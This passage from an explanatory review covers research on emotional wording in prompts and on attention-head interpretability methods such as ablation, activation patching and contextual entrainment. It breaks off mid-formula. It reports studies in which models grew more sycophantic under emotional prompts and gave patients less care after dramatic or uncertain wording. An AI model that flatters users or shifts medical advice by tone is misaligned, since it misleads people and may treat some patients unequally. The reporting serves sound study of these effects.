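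When the prompt included five worked examples, the average emotional phrase raised every model's score in both studies. Selecting the best phrases can't explain these average gains. But neither team tested a neutral sentence in the same place, so any added sentence might have helped. The set-up affected scores far more than the phrases did. With five examples and no emotional phrase, Llama 2 scored 5.08 in one study and 59.39 in the other.

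Several EmotionPrompt phrases also change the task. One asks for a confidence score, and another suggests taking another look at the answer. Any improvement from such a phrase could come from the instruction rather than from emotion.

Li and colleagues also tested three models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. On average, adding an emotional phrase raised the share of true answers from Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, from 77% to 82%, but lowered the share of informative answers from 32% to 5%. With one phrase, all its answers counted as true and none as informative. The test counts "I don't know" as true, so the phrases may have made the model avoid answering.

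In a separate test, 106 people rated GPT-4's answers to 30 questions, each asked with and without an emotional phrase. Ratings were on average 10.9% higher when the phrase was included. GPT-4 answered each version of a question only once. Having many raters makes the ratings of those answers more precise, but it doesn't show how much the answers would vary if GPT-4 wrote them again.

### The attention and gradient explanation

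Both teams tried to explain the gains by measuring how much each word in the prompt contributed to the output of Flan-T5-Large. They called this "input attention" but computed it from the size of a gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a word's vector changes slightly. On a task of judging film reviews, emotional words such as "success" and "boredom" scored highly. The words of the original instruction also scored higher when certain phrases followed them. Both teams concluded that the phrases strengthen the model's representation of the instruction.

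The size of a gradient doesn't show whether a word makes the right answer more likely, because a word that pushes the model towards a wrong answer can also have a large gradient. Flan-T5-Large is also a poor model for explaining why emotional phrases improve answers, because the average phrase made its answers slightly worse. With no examples in the prompt, its score across the 24 Instruction Induction tasks fell from 25.25 to 22.93 with EmotionPrompt and from 25.57 to 24.41 with NegativePrompt.

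### Six emotions and six benchmarks

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tested emotional text that users might write about their own feelings. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a sentence of five to eight words expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, such as "I feel like crying over this mess" for sadness. The researchers then compared accuracy with and without the sentence before the question.

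The main experiment tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on six benchmarks of school maths, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense, difficult general reasoning and everyday social situations. Emotional wording hardly changed accuracy in most combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy varied more on SocialIQA, the benchmark of social situations, but no emotion consistently improved it, and the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. One plausible reason for the larger variation is that an emotional sentence can more easily affect how a model interprets a question about people's feelings and intentions than how it interprets an arithmetic problem.

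Zhao and colleagues also report results on GSM8K, the school maths test, for gpt-oss and for paraphrased questions. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six emotions.

| Model | Question alone | Emotional sentence first | Emotional version, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.97% | 94.62–95.42% | 88.36–93.47% |
| gpt-oss | 94.67% | 92.87–94.90% | 86.96–92.19% |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.00% | 94.62–95.12% | 87.18–93.32% |
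| Qwen3 | 93.93% | 93.74–94.15% | 86.66–92.65% |

An emotional sentence at the start changed accuracy by at most 1.8 points, when an angry one lowered gpt-oss's score. Putting the sentence in the middle or at the end made little difference. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy in every case, by up to 7.8 points. A paraphrase can accidentally alter a number or a condition, so these drops are weak evidence about emotion, but they show the risk of rewriting a whole question to change its tone.

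On the medical questions, Zhao and colleagues compared three strengths of emotional wording, such as "I am angry", "I am very angry" and "I am extremely angry". Accuracy stayed close to the baseline at all three levels and did not fall steadily as the wording grew stronger.

They also had four graduate students write emotional sentences for 250 medical questions, of which 219 had usable reference answers. Qwen3-14B was about as accurate with these sentences as with GPT-4o's. A large difference in accuracy between the two sources is therefore unlikely, but the sample is too small to rule out a difference of a few points. The students' sentences were also milder. For the same question, one student was "frustrated by this ethical dilemma", while GPT-4o wrote "I am absolutely furious about this situation!"

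### Choosing an emotion for each question

Zhao and colleagues also built EmotionRL, a small network that reads a vector representing the question and chooses one of the six emotions. They first ran each language model on every training question with all six emotions and recorded which ones led to a right answer. They then trained the small network to match target weights. If $r_k$ is 1 when emotion $k$ led to a right answer and 0 otherwise, its weight is

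$$w_k = \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6} e^{r_j}}$$

The published formula also subtracts the average reward, but this doesn't change the weights. If two of the six emotions led to a right answer, each of those two gets a weight of 0.29, and each of the other four gets 0.11. If all six or none led to a right answer, the weights are equal and the network learns no preference from that question.

Across the five benchmarks with training data, EmotionRL did at least as well as the average fixed emotion, and its gains over the question alone were small but more consistent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that emotional wording contains a weak signal that depends on the question.

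The comparison doesn't show that the signal comes from emotion. Zhang and colleagues found that even meaningless text helps on some questions and harms on others, so EmotionRL could have learned which of six wordings suits a question, regardless of what they express. Training the same network to choose among six neutral sentences would test this.

### Accuracy, sycophancy and toxicity in GPT-4o mini

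Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, measured sycophancy and toxicity as well as accuracy. They wrote 17 prompts expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity, and used GPT-4o mini to generate 415 more. GPT-4o mini was also the only model they tested, and they used it to score sycophancy and toxicity. They acknowledge this circularity and that they ran no significance tests.

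Accuracy changed most with human-written encouragement, rising from 91% to 93% on factual questions. This could easily be noise, because accuracy without any emotional text ranged from 89% to 93% across the comparisons.

Patel and colleagues measured sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, by having GPT-4o mini give feedback on arguments, maths solutions and poems, with and without emotional text in the prompt. They then used the same model to judge which response was more positive. A score of 0.5 means no difference, and a higher score means that the emotional prompt more often led to the more positive response.

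| Emotional text | Arguments | Maths | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, human-written | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Joy, generated | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Encouragement, human-written | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Encouragement, generated | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Anger, human-written | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Anger, generated | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Insecurity, human-written | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Insecurity, generated | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

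In experiments by Patel and colleagues, human-written encouragement made feedback on poems less positive, and generated expressions of insecurity had the largest effects. These results don't support the paper's conclusions that positive prompts always increase sycophancy and that negative ones barely change it. A more positive response also isn't necessarily more sycophantic, since a model could match a user's cheerful tone and still point out every mistake.

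The toxicity scores fell by less than 2% in every condition. According to the paper, GPT-4o mini rated the prompts with and without the emotional text, so the scores may not measure the toxicity of its responses. Adding mild text to a toxic sentence could by itself lower such a rating.

### Tone in patient messages

Advice often involves choosing between close options, where a small shift can change the recommendation. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested this with medical messages in *The Medium is the Message*. They used 61 cases that paired a GPT-4-generated summary of a cancer patient with the patient's question, and 147 health questions from the Reddit forum r/AskaDocs. Four models read each message and recommended whether the patient should manage the problem at home, visit a clinic, or receive further resources.

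The researchers then altered the style or format of the messages while trying to keep the medical facts the same. Llama-3-8B rewrote the messages in "uncertain" language, to represent a patient with health anxiety, or in "colorful" language, to represent a more dramatic patient. It also swapped or removed references to the patient's gender. Simple text edits added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces. The table gives the increase in changed recommendations over the baseline, in percentage points.

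| Change to the message | Manage at home | Visit a clinic | Further resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Colourful language had the largest effect on all three recommendations and pushed the advice towards less care. On the question about managing at home, it raised the rate of reduced care by 6.5 points and the rate of errors from reduced care by 5.9 points.

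Even extra spaces changed the advice about managing at home by 6.4 points, so roughly half of the effect of colourful language could come from any change to the text, rather than from tone. The gender edits are a better comparison, because the same model made both them and the colourful edits. Colourful language had an effect about 5 points larger than the gender edits, though the reported margins of error overlap.

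The colourful rewrites were also 10% to 15% longer than the originals, and the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote them may have altered medical details. An automatic sentiment measure rated the rewrites as slightly less negative than the originals, so the result is better evidence about dramatic style than about negative emotion.

This is consistent with the small effects that Zhao and colleagues found on medical questions. They added a short sentence before exam questions, which left the medical description unchanged. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test models on exam questions but use them for quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is.

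A change in a model's advice could be reasonable if doctors would also respond to the tone. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares recommendations from clinicians and models on altered medical cases. When the style or the patient's gender changed but the medical content stayed the same, the models changed their treatment recommendations more than the clinicians did. This makes the models' changes harder to defend as sound medical judgement.

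Models that are sensitive to tone could also treat groups of patients unequally. Gourabathina and colleagues cite research in which both people and machine-learning models associated uncertain and colourful language with female authors. A model that recommends less care after such language might therefore disadvantage women even when it has no information about the patient's gender.

### Anxiety questionnaires

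Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), gave GPT-4 a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure a person's current anxiety. It has 20 items, such as "I am tense", each scored from 1 to 4, so the total ranges from 20 to 80. In people, a score of up to 37 indicates little or no anxiety, and 45 or more indicates high anxiety.

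The researchers presented every item in a separate prompt. In one condition, the item came after a first-person story of about 300 words describing a trauma such as a car accident or a military ambush. In another, a relaxation exercise of similar length followed the story.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire alone | 30.8 |
| After a traumatic story | 67.8 |
| After a traumatic story and a relaxation exercise | 44.4 |

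Average scores for the five stories ranged from 61.6 to 77.2, with the highest after a story about military trauma. Two of the relaxation exercises lowered that score only to 70, while one that GPT-4 had written for chatbots lowered it to 45.

Neutral texts raised the questionnaire score less than every traumatic story and lowered it less than every relaxation exercise, so the number of added words can't explain the results. The emotional content of the texts probably does, but it may affect only how the model fills in a questionnaire. After a first-person story about an ambush, a model that continues in the narrator's voice would naturally agree with the statement "I am tense". This would be another case of the prompt's mood carrying over into the model's text.

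Ben-Zion and colleagues describe "anxiety" as a metaphor, without claiming that GPT-4 feels it. They say that managing such states could make models safer, and cite earlier work in which anxiety-inducing prompts increased bias. Their own experiment didn't measure bias, accuracy or advice. A report in the University of Zurich's UZH News lists open questions, including the effect on performance and whether the findings apply to other models and longer conversations.

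### Separating emotion from extra words

Comparing an emotional prompt only with the original can't separate the effect of emotion from the effect of adding any text. The leak rate for expression leakage has the same limitation. Testing neutral sentences of equal length would help separate the two effects.

Ben-Zion and colleagues used neutral texts. Li and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Patel and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues did not use neutral sentences, although the intensity test by Zhao and colleagues comes close, because "I am extremely angry" is only one word longer than "I am angry".

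Replacing an emotional sentence with a neutral one changes the words as well as the emotion. Scrambling the emotional sentence keeps its words but removes most of its meaning. Santana and Vico (2026) used scrambling in an experiment on behaviour in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B 50 tasks with a command-line tool that always failed. Most versions of the experiment inserted a message once the model had tried at least five times and its uncertainty had risen.

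The supportive message told the model that it was not at fault for the failure and could stop or try something else. Another version made the same points impersonally, as a system notice. Two technical messages, one impersonal and one in the first person, suggested possible causes and another approach. The last message contained the words of the supportive message in random order.

| Message | Tasks abandoned | Average attempts | Attention to the message |
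|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 33.2 | – |
| Technical, impersonal | 8% | 33.4 | 0.25 |
| Technical, first person | 12% | 32.7 | 0.30 |
| Supportive, impersonal | 14% | 31.0 | 0.47 |
| Supportive, first person | 36% | 26.7 | 0.43 |
| Supportive, scrambled | 8% | 33.3 | 0.55 |

The scrambled message had no effect on how often the model gave up, so the supportive words alone can't explain the result. But scrambling also removed the permission to stop, and that permission could have caused the result without any emotion. The impersonal version kept the permission, and the model abandoned only 7 of 50 tasks, compared with 18 after the first-person version. Either the personal tone mattered, or "You can stop if you want" was easier for the model to act on than a formal notice. A first-person message that gave permission without any sympathy would help to separate these explanations.

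The scrambled message received the most attention but did not change the model's behaviour. This is another reason to doubt explanations of EmotionPrompt based on how much the emotional words contribute, although that work measured contribution with gradients rather than attention weights. The experiment covers only one small model and one kind of failure.

### Evidence from real use

None of these experiments measured how an assistant responded to people who were actually upset. The Reddit messages come closest because real people wrote the originals, but a language model added the uncertain or dramatic tone. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' medical triage with physicians' judgements, also edits the tone of existing cases, basing its changes on documented patterns in patients' language.

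Records of real conversations would not by themselves show whether tone alone changes a model's advice, because a frightened patient may have worse symptoms than a calm one, so different advice could be correct. To isolate tone, researchers could write a plain version of each real emotional message and ask the patient or a doctor to confirm that both versions describe the same symptoms.

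## How researchers trace a behaviour to particular attention heads

Experiments on outputs can show that an irrelevant sentence changes an answer, but not which parts of the model cause the change. To find those parts, researchers either read values inside the model or, for stronger evidence, change them and let the rest of the computation run.

The toy head from the earlier example can illustrate each method. With "Computers" in the prompt, the head adds 2.00 to the logit of "Berlin" and 0.49 to that of "software". Without it, the head adds 2.64 and 0. Suppose the rest of the model always adds 3 to "Berlin" and 2 to "software". The margin, the logit of "Berlin" minus that of "software", is then 2.51 with "Computers" and 3.64 without it. This head causes the entire loss of 1.13.

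### Reading attention weights

The simplest method is to run the model once and record the attention weights at the position where it predicts the answer. The toy head gives about a quarter of its attention to "Computers". This shows that the head reads from that word, but doesn't show what it writes as a result.

Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could lead to equivalent predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) set the highest weight to zero and often got the same prediction, according to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022). Words with the highest weights still tended to matter more than words with the lowest.

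Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. Attention could be one valid explanation without being the only one. They also trained models to produce alternative attention weights, which did poorly on a diagnostic test of their usefulness. This suggests that the original weights contained information the alternatives lacked. On some datasets, however, giving every word the same weight worked about as well as using the learned weights.

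Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, gave one reason the attention weights can mean so little. In the LSTM models they studied, the vectors at different words were very similar, so shuffling the weights hardly changed the weighted average. If "Computers" and "Germany" had nearly the same vector, it would not matter how the toy head divided its attention between them. When the researchers trained models to keep the vectors distinct, shuffling the weights did change the predictions.

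*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate concerned small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. A transformer has hundreds of heads, and each reads vectors in which earlier layers have already mixed information from different tokens. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concluded that neither side had definitive theoretical support.

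More recently, in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of several GPT-style models. This increased the attention on those tokens by 16–24%. Two models showed no effect on behaviour, one showed preliminary signs of harm, and one showed mixed effects that roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a computation without controlling it. However, they confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. Raising the scores in every head also reveals little about any single head. Attention weights are still useful for choosing which heads to test, but showing that a head causes a behaviour requires an intervention.

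### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures how far a head's output points towards a given token. If $o_h$ is the head's output at the last position and $u_t$ is the unembedding vector for token $t$, then

$$\text{DLA}_h(t) = o_h \cdot u_t$$

Components only add to the residual stream and the unembedding is linear, so each token's logit is a sum with one term per component. The rescaling step before the unembedding, called LayerNorm in many models, is not linear, but researchers usually treat the scale as fixed.

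The toy head's attribution is 2.00 for "Berlin" and 0.49 for "software". Computing it separately for each word the head reads confirms that "Computers" does not lower the attribution for "Berlin", which the attention weights alone could not show.

A high attribution means that the head's output would raise the token's logit if it reached the end of the model unchanged. The measure leaves out any effect through later components, so an early head that passes information to a later one can have an attribution near zero and still be essential. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) notes that the measure becomes less reliable further from the unembedding, which makes researchers more likely to find heads in late layers.

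### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation tests whether the model depends on a head by removing the head's output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on an unrelated prompt.

Activation patching replaces a head's output with the output from the same head on a comparison prompt. To study distraction, a researcher runs the question alone, saves the head's output, and inserts it while the model processes the prompt that includes the distracting text. The table shows the results of these edits on the toy head, assuming that its average output is (1.00, 0.20) and that no other component reacts.

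| Prompt and edit | Logit of "Berlin" | Logit of "software" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without "Computers" | 5.64 | 2.00 | 3.64 |
| With "Computers" | 5.00 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| With "Computers", zero ablation | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| With "Computers", mean ablation | 4.00 | 2.20 | 1.80 |
| With "Computers", patched from the question alone | 5.64 | 2.00 | 3.64 |

Both ablations lower the margin, which shows that the head supports "Berlin". Patching shows that the head also accounts for the whole loss of margin, because restoring its output from the prompt without the distraction restores the margin. A researcher who ran only the ablations might conclude that the head plays no part in the distraction. Patching is therefore the better test of what differs between two prompts, but it requires a matching prompt without the distraction, which a deployed system usually doesn't have.

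### Learned masks over all heads

Testing heads one at a time can miss combinations, and Llama-3.1-8B has $2^{1024}$ possible sets of heads. Niu and colleagues instead trained an on/off switch for every head at once, while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, use a version in which each head $i$ has a learned score $\alpha_i$, and a switch value of 1 removes the head's output:

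$$m_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sigma\left(\frac{\alpha_i + g_i}{\tau}\right) > \frac{1}{2}, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The random noise $g_i$ makes the search try different sets, and the temperature $\tau$ falls during training. A switch that jumps from 0 to 1 gives no gradient to learn from, so training uses the gradient of the smooth sigmoid instead. The search minimises

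$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[M_{\text{ablated}} - M\right] + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where $M$ is the margin between the right answer and the distractor, and $H$ is the number of heads. The first term rewards removals that raise the margin, and the second penalises removing many heads.

Zheng and Shi set $\lambda$ to 0.025, so removing one more of Llama's 1,024 heads adds at most about 0.00002 to the loss, which hardly limits the size of the set. They ranked the heads by learned score, compared four set sizes on held-out prompts, and removed the top 80. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the sign of each learned score to decide whether to remove the head. The number of heads in a published set therefore depends partly on the researchers' choices.

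A successful mask shows that removing the heads it selects together changes the output in the intended direction, but it does not identify every head that carries the distraction. For example, the search would leave the toy head on because removing it lowers the margin.

### Recovery scores

Distraction costs some prompts much more than others, so researchers often divide the margin regained by the margin lost:

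$$R = \frac{M_{\text{edited}} - M_{\text{distracted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{distracted}}}$$

Zheng and Shi give the example of an edit that regains 0.5 on each of two questions. The edit would score 1, or full recovery, if the distractor had removed 0.5 on a question about France's capital, but only 0.25 if the distractor had removed 2 on a question about wheels and cars. For the toy head, patching scores 1 and zero ablation scores −1.34.

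The score becomes unstable when the loss is small. For example, a gain of 0.5 after a loss of 0.05 would score 10. In one test on Mistral-7B, Kukreja and colleagues measured an average loss of 0.107 and a recovery of 168%, with a confidence interval from −388% to 988%. Zheng and Shi avoid this problem by keeping only the 1,722 of 2,280 prompts where the distractor caused a loss of at least 0.5, so their scores describe only prompts on which the distractor did clear harm.

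A score above 1 means that the edit raised the margin by more than the distractor had lowered it, so the edit did more than undo the distraction. Zheng and Shi's main set of heads had an average score of 1.46, with a gain of 4.9 logits. They also report a "clean harm" of −0.99, which seems to mean that removing the heads raised the margin by about one logit even without a distractor. If so, about a fifth of the gain was unrelated to distraction.

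### Self-repair

When a researcher removes a head, later parts of the model may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this after the removal of whole attention layers, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it for single heads across several families of models. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An ablation study would then underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half. The repair was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, removing a helpful head even raised the correct logit.

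The final rescaling can cause some of this self-repair even if no other component changes its output. Removing an output usually shortens the residual stream, and LayerNorm then scales up what remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the rescaling factor rises by 2%. Removing the head leaves 14.5, which rescaling raises to 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this step.

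Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the apparent compensation is already present before the removal. Some later components, which they call counterweights, constantly push against an earlier one, and removing the earlier one releases that push. They vary the strength $\lambda$ of the earlier component's signal, where 1 is normal, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. The later component's contribution follows a straight line:

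$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

If, for example, "own" is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is −0.3, the component contributes −0.2 normally and 0.1 once the signal is gone. This increase of 0.3 looks like a repair, although the component follows the same rule in both cases. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components had a reliable slope, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights.

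Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to rescaling. This does not necessarily contradict the 30% figure, because they mostly changed the values of one or two neurons, which probably alters the length of the residual stream less than removing a head does. Either way, researchers can control for compensation by holding later components at their original outputs and comparing the result with that of an ordinary ablation.

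### Outputs that the model never meets

A head rarely outputs exactly zero, so zero ablation can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation increased the final rescaling on every token they examined, while resample ablation increased it on 91% of tokens.

Setting a neuron to zero also doesn't always remove its signal. Suppose a neuron has a value of 2 for true statements and 3 for false ones. The neutral value is 2.5, so zero is even further to the "true" side than 2. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, where normal values lie between −1 and 1, zeroing the neuron gives a strength of 5 for a true statement and −5 for a false one.

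Researchers can answer this objection by repeating a test with realistic replacement values. On 100 prompts, Zheng and Shi recovered 60.4% of the lost margin by replacing their heads' outputs with those from the clean prompt, a weaker effect than with zero ablation. They changed only the last position, whereas zero ablation covered every position, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of using zeros.

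### Redundant heads

Self-repair can also hide the backup heads that compensate when other heads are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads help the model complete this sentence with "Mary", but removing them changed its margin for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

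A backup that does nothing in the intact model looks just like an irrelevant head in a one-at-a-time test. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much more a head matters once a known set $S$ is gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the output. This score ranked a backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage brought the figure down to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of those particular heads. The method needs a known set to start from, and it can't find backups for heads that nobody has identified.

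### Selection bias and side effects

Researchers exaggerate the effect of the highest-scoring heads if they report the same scores they used to choose them. If none of 1,024 heads had any effect and measurement noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the top 20 would still average about 0.24. On new prompts, their average would be close to zero. Kukreja and colleagues, like Zheng and Shi, address this by choosing heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another.

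Testing on held-out prompts doesn't show whether other heads would have worked as well. To check this, researchers edit the same number of random heads, preferably from the same layers. Zheng and Shi's random sets of 80 heads scored −0.09, and random sets from the same layers scored −0.32. The test is harder to pass when the comparison heads are more like the chosen ones. Kukreja and colleagues recovered 93% of the logit lost to a short irrelevant text by restoring the original outputs of 20 chosen heads in GPT-2 XL. Restoring random heads recovered 5%, but restoring heads matched by selection score recovered 40%.

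An edit can also reduce distraction by damaging abilities that the model needs. Zheng and Shi therefore tested the edited model on ordinary factual questions without a distractor. When they removed heads chosen using only facts about capital cities, the share of questions with the right answer among the model's top three fell from 82.9% to 72.3%. It did not fall when they removed heads chosen using many kinds of fact.

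Such questions can't show whether the model still uses helpful context. On tasks that require learning from examples in the prompt, removing the more broadly chosen heads lowered top-ten accuracy from 66.9% to 61.0%. Kukreja and colleagues check for similar damage with golden context, where a good edit should preserve the benefit of the added sentence.

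## Head-level evidence: why words from the context get repeated

A word's appearance in the prompt makes a model more likely to output it, even if the word has nothing to do with the question. Niu and colleagues named this effect contextual entrainment. They used a learned mask over all the heads of Llama-3.1-8B to find entrainment heads, whose removal reduces the effect. Later studies extended the work to whole sentences, opinions and models of many sizes. Their results differ on whether the same heads cause the repetition for every kind of fact.

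### The banana and mango prompts

Niu and colleagues put different contexts in front of the same question and measured one word from each context. In their main example, the question is "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", and the right answer is "orange".

| Context | Text before the question | Word measured |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
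| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

They built prompts like these from 15 kinds of fact, such as capitals, currencies and the tools used for particular tasks. The facts came from LRE, a dataset in which each entry links two things by a relation. The table shows average results for Llama-3.1-8B, first without the context and then with it.

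| Context | Logit of the context word | Probability of the context word | Logit of the right answer | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 8.94 → 13.02 | 0.48% → 3% | 16.72 → 17.47 | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | 3.05 → 7.96 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 16.68 → 15.45 | 38% → 35% |
| Random | 3.19 → 7.19 | 0.034% → 0.35% | 16.69 → 15.52 | 38% → 34% |

The context word's logit rose by 4 to 5 in all three conditions. Its average probability rose about sixfold with related contexts, tenfold with random ones and thirtyfold with irrelevant ones. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, a random word became about 100 times as likely. Niu and colleagues summarise the increase as 10- to 100-fold.

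Because the starting probabilities are tiny, a word like "Ottawa" still has a probability of only 0.25% after a thirtyfold rise, and entrainment alone would rarely make it the answer. The risk is greater for a word that was already a plausible answer, such as the colour of another fruit.

The random condition shows that entrainment does not require a related meaning, since "Promotion" is unrelated to mangoes and to the kind of answer expected, but meaning does affect the size of the effect. False statements had a consistently stronger effect than true ones. For example, when the question was which continent Greece is on, "Africa" gained more from the statement that Japan is in Africa than "Asia" gained from the statement that Japan is in Asia. A text with one false claim may be more likely to contain another of the same kind, which would make repeating the false word a better prediction,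 but the experiment did not test this explanation.

Entrainment explains why "Ottawa" becomes more likely, but not why the right answer's logit fell by about 1.2 after irrelevant and random contexts. This fall is also less general than the rise for words from the context. In the tuned Llama model, random words lowered the right answer's logit by 0.95, but irrelevant sentences raised it slightly, by 0.11.

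### Induction heads and copying without a cue

Researchers already knew that some attention heads copy words from earlier in the prompt. If a prompt contains token A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. In an example from Niu and colleagues, a meaningless sequence contains "node struction" and later ends with "node", and the model predicts "struction" next.

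In the small models where Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads, copying takes two steps. An early head adds information to each position about the token just before it, so the position of "struction" records that "node" came before it. When "node" appears again, the induction head in a later layer attends to the position with that record and copies its token, "struction".

Niu and colleagues argue that entrainment, unlike induction copying, needs no repeated cue. They also argue that its strength varies with meaning, whereas induction copying works about as well on nonsense.

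Only some of their prompts can show the first difference. In the related example, "are" comes just before "white" and is also the last word of the question, so an induction head could produce the whole increase for "white". The irrelevant example is better evidence, because "is" comes before "Ottawa" but the question ends in "are". The random example is better still, because no word comes before "Promotion".

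In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues tested the role of the cue more directly by removing the earlier cue while keeping the copied word, its position and the end of the prompt the same. Copying became weaker but did not disappear. They call the remaining copying "parroting" and report that the same heads copy more when a cue is available. One head can therefore show both induction and cue-free copying, and a list of entrainment heads may well include induction heads.

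### What switching off the heads does

Niu and colleagues ran a separate search for each kind of fact. The search selected 36 of the 1,024 heads for capital cities. For the other kinds of fact, the number ranged from 30 heads (2.9%) for the language of a country to 110 (10.7%) for the company behind a product.

The table shows the effect of switching off the 36 heads on questions about capitals. The context names another country's capital.

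| Measure | Heads on, no context | Heads on, with context | Heads off, no context | Heads off, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the context word | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Average rank of the context word | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |
| Logit of the right answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |

The context raised the logit of the wrong city by 4.24 with the heads on, but by only 0.14 with them off. It raised the logit of the right answer by 1.17 with the heads on and by 1.72 with them off. So with the heads off, the model could still use the sentence as a hint about the kind of answer expected, even though it had almost stopped repeating the city.

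This relation contains only 24 countries. The test prompts must therefore either cover two or three new countries or reuse countries from the search, so the result is weak evidence about countries outside the search.

One of the examples suggests that the heads do more than repeat words. The prompt falsely stated that Germany's capital is Moscow, then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" was the second most likely token and "Moscow" the fourth. Removing the heads lowered them to 53rd and 68th. "Berlin" appears nowhere in the prompt, but the model associates it with Germany, so these heads seem to contribute to something like semantic leakage too.

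Niu and colleagues describe the side effects as small to negligible. The model still solved all the two-digit additions, and its scores on spelling correction and translation from examples fell by at most 3 points. The evidence on factual questions is less clear. For all 15 relations, the published results after the removal are the same whether the right answer must be among the top three tokens or the top ten. This would mean that no right answer ranked from fourth to tenth, so one set of figures is probably a mistake.

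If the top-ten figures are correct, accuracy changed by at most 4 points for 14 relations but fell from 97% to 83% on questions about which continent a landmark is on. When only the most likely token counted, accuracy on which country a landmark is in fell from 72.0% to 54.5%. Niu and colleagues consider that measure unreliable because some questions have several good answers; an apple, for example, can be red or green. Removing Zheng and Shi's capital-city heads also damaged factual recall, so removing heads chosen for one relation may do harm elsewhere.

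### Whole sentences

People mostly read sentences, and a small rise in each word's probability could add up. Liu and Chu, in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how much more likely a model becomes to repeat an entire context sentence. If the sentence $c$ has $n$ tokens and $q$ is the question, the measure is

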